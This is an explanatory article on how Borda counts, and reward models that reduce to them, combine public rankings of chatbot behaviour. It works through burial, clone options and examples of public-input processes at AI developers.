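# Borda counts of public rankings of AI behaviour: burial, added options and how to guard against both

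## How the Borda count works and where it is weak

The Borda count is a voting rule that turns many people's rankings into a single one. Each voter lists the options from best to worst, and an option earns one point for every option below it on that ballot. The option with the most points wins. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, presented the method to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, and universities, learned societies and sports awards still use it. Some AI developers now ask members of the public to rank possible behaviours for a chatbot, and the usual ways of combining those rankings amount to a Borda count.

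### Why a developer would ask the public

Some companies that train chatbots write down how they should behave in a constitution, a set of principles that developers train an AI model to follow. One example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the intended behaviour of the models in the company's products. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, staff use the spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and the company is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

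Many of the questions a constitution has to settle have no expert answer. Reasonable people differ, for example, on whether a chatbot should give its opinion of a tax cut when a user asks, and whatever the company picks becomes the default for everybody. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues, roughly, that the public should be consulted because defaults are powerful and no single institution should settle them for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

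OpenAI used the rankings to look for passages in the Model Spec that needed changing, and the proposals then went through internal review, so it didn't accept or reject any behaviour by adding up points. For a developer who wants to combine such ballots into one collective order, the obvious rule is to average each option's position. On complete ballots, this always produces the same order as the Borda count, because an option with a better average position has more options ranked below it across the ballots.

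### A worked example

Political questions make a realistic test. On its alignment blog, OpenAI lists the presentation of perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum among the principles behind the study's prompts. Suppose, then, that 100 people rank three ways in which a chatbot could answer a contested political question:

- **B**: lay out the main views
- **V**: give its own view when asked
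- **R**: refuse to discuss it

| Voters | First place (2 points) | Second place (1 point) | Last place (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | V | B | R |
| 40 | B | V | R |
| 15 | R | B | V |

If every ballot is sincere, meaning that it states the voter's real order of preference, B wins with 140 points. It gets 45 from V's supporters, 80 from its own and 15 from R's. V gets 130 points, 90 from its own supporters and 40 from B's. R gets only 30, all from its own 15 supporters.

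Borda's 1784 memoir, *On elections by ballot*, gave one point for last place, two for the next and so on. Starting from one instead of zero here would add 100 to every total and leave the order unchanged, but the equal steps between places do matter. Borda argued that a ballot reading A, B, C gives no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, so the distance from first to second must count the same as the distance from second to third. This is an assumption about strength of preference, which the ballots don't record because they show only order.

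Comparing the options two at a time gives the same totals. B has head-to-head majorities over R, by 85 to 15, and over V, by 55 to 45, and its votes in the two contests add up to its 140 points. V beats R by 85 to 15 and gets 45 votes against B, which gives its 130. Borda proved that the totals match in general. With three options, a voter who ranks an option first supports it in both of its contests, a voter who ranks it second supports it in one, and a voter who ranks it last supports it in neither, so an option's points equal the votes it gets in its two-way contests.

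A Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary and critic the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here, B is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The two often coincide but don't have to, and sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the smallest case, in which three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each option loses one of its head-to-head votes by two to one.

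If the 100 people had named only their favourites, V would have won with 45 votes. Borda designed his rule to prevent results like this. In his example, 21 electors choose among three candidates, and the candidate with the most first places, 8, is ranked last by the other 13. Under the Borda count, that candidate drops from first to third. The rule works because it counts the lower places on the ballot, which are also the places a voter can most easily falsify.

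### Burial

The 45 people who want the chatbot to give its own view can see that B is V's main rival. If 11 of them submit the ranking V, R, B instead of their real order, V, B, R, then B loses 11 points and falls to 129, R rises to 41, and V stays at 130. V wins by one point, whereas ten such ballots would have produced a tie between V and B.

This is burial, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one really places it so that a preferred option wins. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) distinguishes it from compromising, in which a voter moves an acceptable option up to help it beat something worse. Burial doesn't require voters to move their first choice, so the 11 people still have V first. No single ballot looks odd, since a person could sincerely want the chatbot's opinion and, failing that, want silence. The points they give R could help it win, but with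 R at 41 that danger is remote. The number of voters needed for burial to work depends on the margin and on how far each ballot can push the rival down. In a small group, one may be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an election with five voters and four candidates in which C beats A by 10 points to 9. If one voter whose real order is A, C, B, D writes A, B, D, C instead, A wins by 9 to 8.

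A better rule cannot remove the temptation to rank insincerely. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that choose one winner from rankings when three or more options could win and voters may rank them in any order. Unless such a rule lets one person dictate the outcome, there is some set of preferences at which at least one voter gets a better result by ranking insincerely. The theorem does not show how common such situations are, so it is no reason to treat all rules as equally bad.

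Borda's contemporaries had already spotted this problem in his method. *The French Connection* (Barnett, 2021), a history of the early theory of voting, relates the objection that a voter could swing the result by putting a favourite's strongest competitor last. Borda reportedly answered, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." The version published by the Mathematical Association of America cites page 130 of Jean Mascart's 1919 biography of Borda for the remark, while *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) takes it from page 182 of a 1958 book by Duncan Black. The remark may be apocryphal, since both books came out more than a century after Borda died in 1799 and his 1784 memoir contains no such sentence. It is still accurate about the count, because B's 140 points can be taken at face value only if voters rank the options honestly.

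### A clone on the ballot

Whoever writes the ballot can change the result even when every voter is honest. Suppose the 100 ballots are sincere again, but there is a fourth option, V2, a lightly reworded version of V in which the chatbot gives its own view when asked, with a sentence of apology. Every voter finds V2 slightly worse than V, so they all rank it directly below V. V2 is a clone, an option so similar to another that every voter ranks the two next to each other. With four options, the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

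| Voters | Ranking | Points for V | Points for V2 | Points for B | Points for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | V, V2, B, R | 135 | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| 40 | B, V, V2, R | 80 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| 15 | R, B, V, V2 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | | **230** | **130** | **195** | **45** |

V now wins by 230 points to 195, even though nobody has changed or misreported their preferences and 55 of the 100 people still prefer B to V. V2 itself finishes far behind.

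In ordinary plurality elections, where each person names one favourite, similar candidates instead hurt each other by splitting the vote. If 10 of V's 45 supporters liked V2 better, V would drop to 35 votes and B would win with 40. With the same 10 voters preferring V2, the Borda count would put V ahead of B by 220 points to 195. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, generalised the requirement that a rule avoid vote splitting into a test that a rule can fail in either direction. Plurality fails because adding a clone hurts the original option, and the Borda count fails because adding one helps it.

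Burial and the clone both widen the gap between V and B on the ballots of V's supporters. On the original ballots, 45 people rank V one step above B and 55 rank it one step below, so V trails B by 10 points. Burial widens the gap to two steps for 11 of V's supporters, and the clone does so for all 45. Under Borda's assumption that steps are equal, the wider gap counts as a stronger preference, although nobody's preference has become stronger.

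The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the principle at stake its modern name, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) defines it as the requirement that if each voter's preference between two candidates is the same in two elections, the two results must also agree about those candidates. Whether B or V comes out ahead should therefore depend only on how people order B and V. The 11 buriers kept B and V in the same order but moved R, and this flipped the result between B and V. An option that cannot win, but whose presence changes which other option wins, is irrelevant in this sense.

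The effect can be larger than one swapped pair. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters all rank X last of four options, and the Borda order of the other three is A, B, C. Four of the voters then move X up without changing how they order A, B and C. The Borda order of those three becomes C, B, A, and X still finishes last.

Pierre Daunou, a historian and statesman, recommended Borda's method to the Academy's successor in 1795. In 1801, after Napoleon Bonaparte asked for a review of the voting system, Daunou argued against the method in his report. In the MAA article's translation, he objects that Borda's results for two candidates are "variable according to the number of their other competitors", whereas a voter's preference between the two is one fixed judgement. Arrow's condition, published 150 years later, rules out the same dependence on other candidates.

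Other voting rules fail independence too. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of building a collective ranking can satisfy independence for every possible set of ballots while also respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Some theorists conclude that the condition is too strict. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that it prevents a rule from taking any account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Maskin proposes a weaker condition and shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with several other axioms, which nearly all voting rules in use satisfy.

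This is a serious defence, but it offers little reassurance to someone drawing up a ballot. According to Maskin, the weaker condition still rules out spoilers, meaning candidates who make a similar candidate lose by drawing off support. V2 instead helps V by making it look more strongly preferred than it is. A rule that infers strength of preference from rankings cannot distinguish a real difference in strength from one created by the choice of options on the ballot.

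### How often, by how many people and with what harm

Every serious ranking rule can be manipulated, so it is more useful to compare how often each one is vulnerable. Green-Armytage simulated elections under eight rules and counted those in which a group of voters could vote insincerely and get a winner they all preferred. The voters' preferences were drawn at random, generated by a model in which voters favour the nearest candidate in a space of issues, or taken from Americans' ratings of politicians in surveys from 1968 to 2008. The rules fell into clear groups, except in very large electorates with random preferences, where most rules were nearly always open to manipulation. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, and the two-round runoff were vulnerable least often. Plurality came in the middle, as did minimax, which always elects a Condorcet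 winner if there is one. The Borda count was in the most vulnerable group, with approval voting and rating scales.

Across all eight rules combined, voters could change the result in at least 94% of the vulnerable elections with a crude strategy of ranking the challenger first and the candidate who would have won under sincere voting last. Green-Armytage also measured how often a losing candidate could get a better result by joining the race, and the Borda count did worst of all on this measure.

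The effect of burial depends on how many people do it. The mathematician Donald Saari, a long-standing advocate of the Borda count, showed that among rules that award fixed points for each place on a ballot, it has the fewest situations in which a small percentage of voters can alter the outcome. Green-Armytage allowed groups of any size, so the two results are compatible. Under the Borda count, a few isolated buriers among thousands of participants will seldom matter, but an organised bloc often will. Saari's comparison leaves out instant-runoff voting, which does not use fixed points.

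Lehtinen argues that insincere voting can improve Borda results. He simulated elections with three candidates and 201 voters, each of whom had only a noisy impression of what the others wanted. The candidate with the highest total benefit to the voters won more often when voters ranked strategically than when they all ranked sincerely. This is because people who barely tolerate their second choice are more willing to bury it than people who like it almost as much as their first, so insincere ballots reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, which sincere rankings leave out.

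By this reasoning, V's one-point win in the example might be fair if the 11 buriers were people who could hardly bear option B, but the reasoning wouldn't apply if they were following a campaign's instructions. Lehtinen's model excludes coalitions and added options, the two things a developer with a publicly advertised survey has most reason to fear.

### What speaks for the Borda count

Defenders of the rule have traditionally said that it picks fair compromises, and the sincere ballots support that claim. Nobody puts B last, while 15 people put V last and 85 put R last. Laying out the main views is the first choice of a minority, but everyone else finds it acceptable. That is an attractive property in a default that reaches millions of people who disagree about politics.

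On sincere ballots, the Borda count cannot elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest. Such an option gets less than half of the votes in each contest, so its total must be below the average for all options, and the winner's total can never be below average. In the example, the average is 100 and R has 30. Plurality voting can elect such an option, as it does in Borda's example with 21 electors.

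Theorists disagree about which option should win when the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner differ. In Condorcet's own example, which has 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, yet B wins on points by 109 to 101. For Condorcet's side, A is the stable choice because no other option could beat it in a majority vote. Saari replies that 33 of the 81 ballots form balanced cycles, in which A, B and C each hold every place equally often, and that these should cancel out. Of the 48 ballots left, 28 rank the options B, A, C and 20 rank them A, B, C, which favours B. B also has more first places among all 81 voters, with 39 against 31 for A, while each has 11 last places. If the 81 people had been ranking rules for chatbot behaviour and B were adopted, 41 of them would vote to replace it with A.

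## Finding out whether a public-input process uses the Borda count

Developers who consult the public seldom name the voting rule they use, and some apply one without thinking of the exercise as a vote. An outsider usually has to infer the rule from a description of the method. Several rules use ranked ballots, so a reader has to identify a Borda count by the arithmetic that combines the ballots into one order. How the developer used that order also matters, because people have little reason to manipulate a count if the result only appears in a chart.

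A Borda count may be reported as total points, an average position or an average win rate, which is the share of votes an option gets across its head-to-head contests. In the example with 100 voters, B's 140 points correspond to an average position of 1.60 and a win rate of 70%, because B gets 140 of the 200 votes in its two contests. V's 130 points correspond to 1.70 and 65%. A method section that mentions "mean rank" or "win rate against the other responses" is therefore probably describing a Borda count. The same is true, though less obviously, of one that mentions a Bradley–Terry model.

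### OpenAI's crowd rankings

OpenAI's collective alignment study collected rankings, the kind of ballot a Borda count needs. Staff then tried two ways of drawing proposals from disagreements between the participants and the Model Spec Ranker, a model OpenAI had told to apply its Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and written justifications, drafted changes to the spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other version, a researcher wrote the proposals and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them, contradicted them or were irrelevant.

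The automated version used the crowd's rankings as a target, so its exposure to burial depends on how OpenAI measured closeness. The company's post gives no formula. One natural measure is the share of pairwise preferences on which the ranker and the participants agree. Choosing the order that matches the most pairwise preferences is called the Kemeny rule, which is different from a Borda count. On the sincere ballots in the example, the order B, V, R matches 225 of the 300 pairwise preferences and V, B, R matches 215. If 11 of V's supporters bury B, the figures fall to 214 and 204, so B, V, R is still ahead. The gap stays the same because the two orders differ only in how they rank B and V, and the buriers ranked V above B on their sincere ballots too.

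Another natural measure would average the participants' rankings into one crowd order and compare the ranker with that order. This would be a Borda count, and the same 11 people would change the target from B, V, R to V, B, R. Anyone assessing such a process has to ask the developer which of the two measures it used.

Whether OpenAI used the Borda count would not have settled any rule, because an internal review weighed the participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside, and it did not take the final wording back to the participants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a group of staff from across its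 departments approves the final text.

The follow-up work does use a true Borda count. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of rubrics, which list what participants wanted a response to a given prompt to do or avoid. To test whether scores based on the rubrics matched people's preferences, they asked 982 people to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. For each prompt, they averaged each response's position across participants' rankings and sorted the responses by that average.

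Hitzig and colleagues used this order to test the rubrics. They checked how many of the three pairs of responses to each prompt were ranked the same way by the rubric scores and by the crowd's averaged ranking. The full rubrics matched the crowd on 75% of pairs and a shortened version on 76%, where chance would give 50%. The rubric scores matched individual participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time. No rule for a chatbot depended on any of these figures, so if some participants had buried a response, the likely harm would have been a misleading estimate of how well the rubrics work.

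An earlier crowd ranking had slightly more influence. For each prompt, a language model wrote two new versions of the response that the original participants had ranked highest. The slate for the new test consisted of that response and the two new versions.

The rubrics themselves come from ratings, which are combined differently. Participants scored each criterion from −10 to 10, and a criterion's weight in the full version is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 weighs as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. Participants can't bury a criterion by moving it down a list, but they can still gain influence by giving extreme scores.

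### Why a Bradley–Terry score gives the Borda order

Most preference data in AI development comes from annotators who see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, not from anything that looks like an election. A developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, and trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r(y) is the score of y and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as y's score rises further above z's.

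The model assumes that quality has one true scale and that annotators disagree because they judge it with some noise. If they disagree because they want different things, fitting the model combines their preferences by Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

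Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses, and let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Suppose that the data cover every pair equally and that each response can have any score at all. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise the loss

L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum, a small change in any one score cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) must be zero. Two terms in the loss involve both y and a given rival z, one for the people who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. Their combined derivative simplifies to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). Adding this up over all rivals and setting the total to zero gives

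Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda points divided by the number of voters. The right side is the expected number of contests y wins against the other responses under the model. Adding one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, makes the right side the same function for every response, Σ σ(t − r(z)) over the whole set, evaluated at t = r(y). This function increases with t, so one response has more Borda points than another exactly when it has a higher score.

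In the example, the shares are 55% for B over V, 85% for B over R and 85% for V over R. The left sides of the equations are 1.40 for B, 1.30 for V and 0.30 for R, the earlier totals of 140, 130 and 30 divided by 100. Only differences between scores matter, so R's can be fixed at zero. The equations then give B a score of 1.82 and V a score of 1.66. The fitted model predicts a 54% chance that B beats V, 86% that B beats R and 84% that V beats R. Each prediction differs slightly from the actual share, but each option's expected wins add up to the correct total.

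Burial works here too, although nobody fills in a ranking. Suppose 11 of V's supporters say they prefer R when they see B next to R. B's share in that comparison falls to 74%, its total falls to 1.29, and V moves ahead.

| Measure | Sincere: B | Sincere: V | Sincere: R | 11 buriers: B | 11 buriers: V | 11 buriers: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 140 | 130 | 30 | 129 | 130 | 41 |
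| Average position | 1.60 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 2.59 |
| Average win rate | 70% | 65% | 15% | 64.5% | 65% | 20.5% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.82 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fitted model now predicts a very slight preference for V over B, although 55 of the 100 people still choose B when they see the two together. Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

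Training can magnify small differences in score, such as V's lead of about 0.015. In the idealised case, it multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. With β at 10, training on the sincere scores would multiply B's probability by a factor about five times as large as V's. After the burial by eleven people, B's factor would be slightly smaller than V's, even though B would keep its majority.

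### The conditions behind the theorem

A developer who collects complete rankings and splits them into pairs, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice, covers every pair equally. If each response also has its own free score, the fit is equivalent to a Borda count. When the data are collected as separate comparisons, responses may appear at different rates. The theorem then still holds in a modified form, in which a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a rival drawn at those same rates.

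The rates at which options are drawn can decide the winner. With the 11 buriers, V is ahead when all three options are drawn equally often. If R made up only 30% of the draws and B and V 35% each, B would be ahead again, because the insincere answers concern R and would count for less. If developers choose pairs in some other way, so that one response is mostly compared with weak responses and another with strong ones, even the modified theorem no longer applies. Developers who describe a reward model should therefore report how they chose the pairs.

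The proof also requires that a minimum exist. If one response won every comparison, its best-fitting score would be infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores. The penalty does not change the order, because it adds another term that rises with r(y) to the right side of the equation.

#### Majority labels

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair of responses, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule rather than the Borda count.

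In the example, majority labels make B's 55 to 45 win over V count for as much as its 85 to 15 win over R. B wins two contests, V wins one and R wins none, with or without the 11 buriers. V's supporters would have to reverse B's majority over R, which takes 36 of them, and even then they would get only a three-way tie in which each option wins one contest. But majority labels hide how divided people were, because a response that 51% prefer looks the same in the data as one that everybody prefers.

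A dataset's documentation usually shows which rule is in use. The rule is close to Copeland if a vote among annotators produces one label per pair, and close to Borda if every annotator's choice goes into the fit.

#### Reward models without free scores

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for each response. This lets it score responses no annotator has seen, but it also means that changing one score changes others. As a result, the model can violate unanimity, which the Borda count guarantees, meaning that if every voter prefers one option to another, the preferred option always gets more points.

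A crude example shows how it can fail. Suppose we add V2, the version of V with a sentence of apology, and all 100 people rank it directly below V. Suppose also that the reward model can use only length, and that the refusal has 1 sentence, V has 10, V2 has 11 and B has 12. In every comparison except V against V2, the majority prefers the longer response. The best fit therefore rewards length, and V2 scores higher than V although everyone prefers V. The model could score V above V2 only by penalising length, which would make it wrong about most other comparisons.

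Actual reward models use far richer features than the example, but the problem can still occur. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that it can arise whenever developers fit a linear score to fixed features, as some do by adding one trainable layer to a pretrained language model. Later work extends the result to more flexible models. These proofs show that the fit goes wrong for some populations, but not how often developers encounter such populations. For someone classifying a process, the theorem about Borda counts is best treated as describing the fitting procedure's target. The trained model may depart from that target in either direction, and it can also inherit the Borda count's vulnerability to clones.

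### Agreeing and disagreeing with statements

In the best-known attempt to write an AI constitution from public input, participants voted on statements instead of ranking them. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements.

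Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which is the estimated probability that a random member of the first group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72. One with unanimous support in the first group and 50% in the second scores only 0.50, however large the first group is. Multiplying is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

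The researchers worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion, because repeated statements would have given some ideas extra weight in training. The team then rewrote the statements as instructions, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution in all nine social categories tested, and did about equally well at language and mathematics.

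This isn't a Borda count, because a person's vote on one statement doesn't restrict their vote on any other. V's supporters can approve of both V and B, and they don't have to put anything last. However, the process doesn't choose between rival options. Suppose each of the 100 people in the example agreed with their first two options, and Polis separated V's 45 supporters from the other 55. B would score 1.00. Everyone in the first group and 40 of the 55 in the second would agree with V, giving it a score of 0.73 on the raw shares. Both would pass the cut-off of 0.723, so the constitution would require the chatbot both to give its own view and to lay out the main views instead.

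Insincere voting is also possible. Because the team stopped at 95 ideas, a participant could in principle disagree with a statement they liked to make room for another, though this would affect only statements near the cut-off. The researchers' own choices probably mattered more, since they decided how to moderate, merge and reword the statements and where to stop. Huang and colleagues list these as subjective decisions and published their data and code.

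### Rankings without a Borda count

Knowing that a process uses rankings is not enough to tell whether it uses the Borda count. The Habermas Machine, for example, was presented by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024 as an AI mediator for groups that disagree about a political question. Participants write down their opinions, a language model drafts several possible group statements, and another model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings by the Schulze method rather than the Borda count.

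Under the Schulze method, an option that beats every other option head-to-head wins. If the majorities run in a circle, the method compares chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and elects the option with the strongest chains. In the example, B wins even if 11 of V's supporters bury it, because it keeps its majorities over both rivals.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that applies the same rule to rankings made by AI agents. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins discussions on their behalf. It can propose a group statement, and it ranks all the statements in the discussion. When a statement is added, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revise them. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

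Low and colleagues used the same rankings to compare the Schulze winner with the winner of a Bradley–Terry fit in ten discussions. Each ranking covered every statement and each statement had its own free score, so by the theorem the Bradley–Terry winner is also the Borda winner. Two AI judges, given each agent's opinion and notes on its user, compared each winning statement with a baseline that a single language model had written from all the opinions. One judge found that the Schulze winner represented agents better than the baseline in 62% of the clear-cut cases, and the Bradley–Terry winner in 57%. The other judge's figures were 93% and 88%. Both judges rated the Bradley–Terry winners 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale of how specific and usable the statements were.

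These differences are small. The two judges differed by about 31 percentage points on the same statements, so a five-point gap between the rules is hard to interpret. Who wrote the statements mattered more. When a language model wrote all the candidates and the agents only ranked them, the winners beat the baseline in at most 36% of cases. Low and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule does not explain the trade-off they found between representative and specific statements.

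The result is somewhat reassuring about the Borda count when rankings are reasonably honest. It doesn't test burial, because nobody organised a campaign and few users watched their agents closely. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

### Public input in 2026

Recent projects have moved from ballots towards conversation. In a Google DeepMind experiment, Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 people to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). Each participant tried three procedures: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model. In the discussions, a separate AI agent drafted the budget and revised it as the others responded. Most participants preferred to speak for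 themselves, but they rated being represented by an agent above the single model.

Participants in such a process submit no ranking that they could falsify, but they can gain influence in other ways. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and varied the instructions given to each agent. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Stating preferences as numbers also helped, and helped more when the agent didn't exaggerate them. This last result is encouraging, because under a Borda count the equivalent exaggeration, ranking a rival last, gives a voter more influence than an honest ranking.

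*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for national AI models, using Denmark as a case. A deliberative body would mark each provision of the constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open ("underdetermined"). A contested provision would have a main text and at least one minority text of equal standing. In the example with B and V, the body could adopt B as the main text and V as a minority text if the disagreement survived informed discussion, concerned values and divided identifiable groups. The procedure has been tested only in simulation, where the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens were bad actors, as long as people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats in the deliberative body.

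Anthropic has gathered views without any formal vote. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Neither exercise produced a collective ranking of options. *Claude's Constitution*, the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, credits contributors inside and outside the company.

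Research on how to combine preferences does mention the Borda count by name. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, that ranks possible responses while the chatbot is in use. It also reports results for the Borda count, the Copeland rule and plurality for comparison. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an AI judge ranks the responses of several models against each of the 75 clauses of the constitution from the Polis exercise, and the rankings are combined in several ways, including a Borda count. Each "voter" in that count is a combination of a clause and a question, and the options are models, so the count measures how well the models follow rules that people have already chosen.

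None of these projects used a Borda count to pick the rules. More broadly, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that large AI developers have explored democratic methods but have not meaningfully adopted them. For now, the Borda count affects chatbots most directly through reward models, which their makers seldom describe as a form of voting.

| Process | Ballot | Rule | Who makes the final decision |
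|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | Ranking of four responses | Agreement with the crowd's rankings, formula not published | OpenAI staff |
| CoVal validation test | Ranking of three responses | Borda count | No decision; the order was a yardstick |
| Reward model, all choices kept | Choice between two responses, or a ranking | Approximately a Borda count | The developer |
| Reward model, majority labels | Choice between two responses | Approximately the Copeland rule | The developer |
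| Collective Constitutional AI | Agree, disagree or pass | Group-aware consensus with a cut-off | The research team |
| Habermolt | Ranking by AI agents | Schulze method | The count picks a statement, which binds nobody |
| Google DeepMind's agent experiment | Interview or discussion | None; an AI agent drafts the budget | No decision; a research experiment |
| Living constitutions | Proposals and deliberation | None; provisions marked by status | A deliberative body, if a country adopts the design |
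| Anthropic's interviews and dialogues | None | None | Anthropic |

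## Judging whether the people ranking could and would bury a rival

A developer who uses a Borda count, openly or through a reward model, needs to know how easily burial could change the result. The margin and the length of the ballot determine how many insincere ballots that would take. Whether enough people would cast them depends on what they know, what they want and how well they can organise. Surveys about chatbot rules provide little direct evidence on this, so most of the evidence has to come from laboratory elections with small cash prizes.

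### The number of buriers needed

Suppose the leading option is g points ahead of a challenger, and each burier can move the leader down d places. Each of these ballots lowers the leader's total by d points and doesn't change the challenger's, so the challenger wins if there are more than g/d buriers. In the example with 100 voters, g is 10 and d is 1, so V needs 11 buriers.

Voters can bury a rival further on a longer ballot. With m options, a voter who sincerely ranks the challenger first and the leader second can push the leader down m − 2 places, which is one place with three options, two with four and four with six. Adding filler options that nobody wants therefore makes burial more effective. Voters who already rank the leader low have less room to move it down.

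The threshold is easier to judge as a share of V's 45 supporters, and eleven is 24% of them. They also run little risk if everybody else is sincere. The points they take from B go to R, but even if all 45 buried B, V would still win with 130 points to B's 95 and R's 75, so they don't need to know the exact margin.

Surveys that cover many questions may have few ballots for each. The CoVal validation test had at most about 140 per prompt, and other designs could have far fewer. In a panel of 17, with 8 people on V's side, 7 on B's and 2 on R's, B beats V by 24 points to 23 if nobody buries. One V supporter burying B would produce a tie, and two would elect V. If the ballot had a fourth option that everyone else ranked last, a single burier could push B down two places and elect V alone.

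Chance is an even bigger problem in a panel of this size. If a developer drew panels of 17 at random from a large population divided like the 100 voters, B would lead V by exactly one point in about 19% of them, but V would lead in about 34% even without burial. Collecting more ballots per question reduces both problems. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, B would lead by 100 points and V's side would need 101 buriers.

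### Burial by both sides

B's supporters can bury V as well. If all 45 of V's supporters and all 40 of B's supporters bury each other's favourite (mutual burial), R wins with 115 points, although 85 of the 100 people consider it the worst option.

| Who buries | B | V | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 140 | 130 | 30 | B |
| 11 of V's supporters | 129 | 130 | 41 | V |
| All 45 of V's supporters | 95 | 130 | 75 | V |
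| 22 of V's supporters and 20 of B's | 118 | 110 | 72 | B |
| All 45 of V's supporters and all 40 of B's | 95 | 90 | 115 | R |

R wins only if at least 71 of the 85 people bury. If the two sides bury at the same rate, their insincere ballots nearly cancel out. B stays ahead until about 85% of each side is burying, when R overtakes it, and V never wins. A developer therefore has more to fear from one side organising to bury while the other ranks sincerely than from burial being common on both sides.

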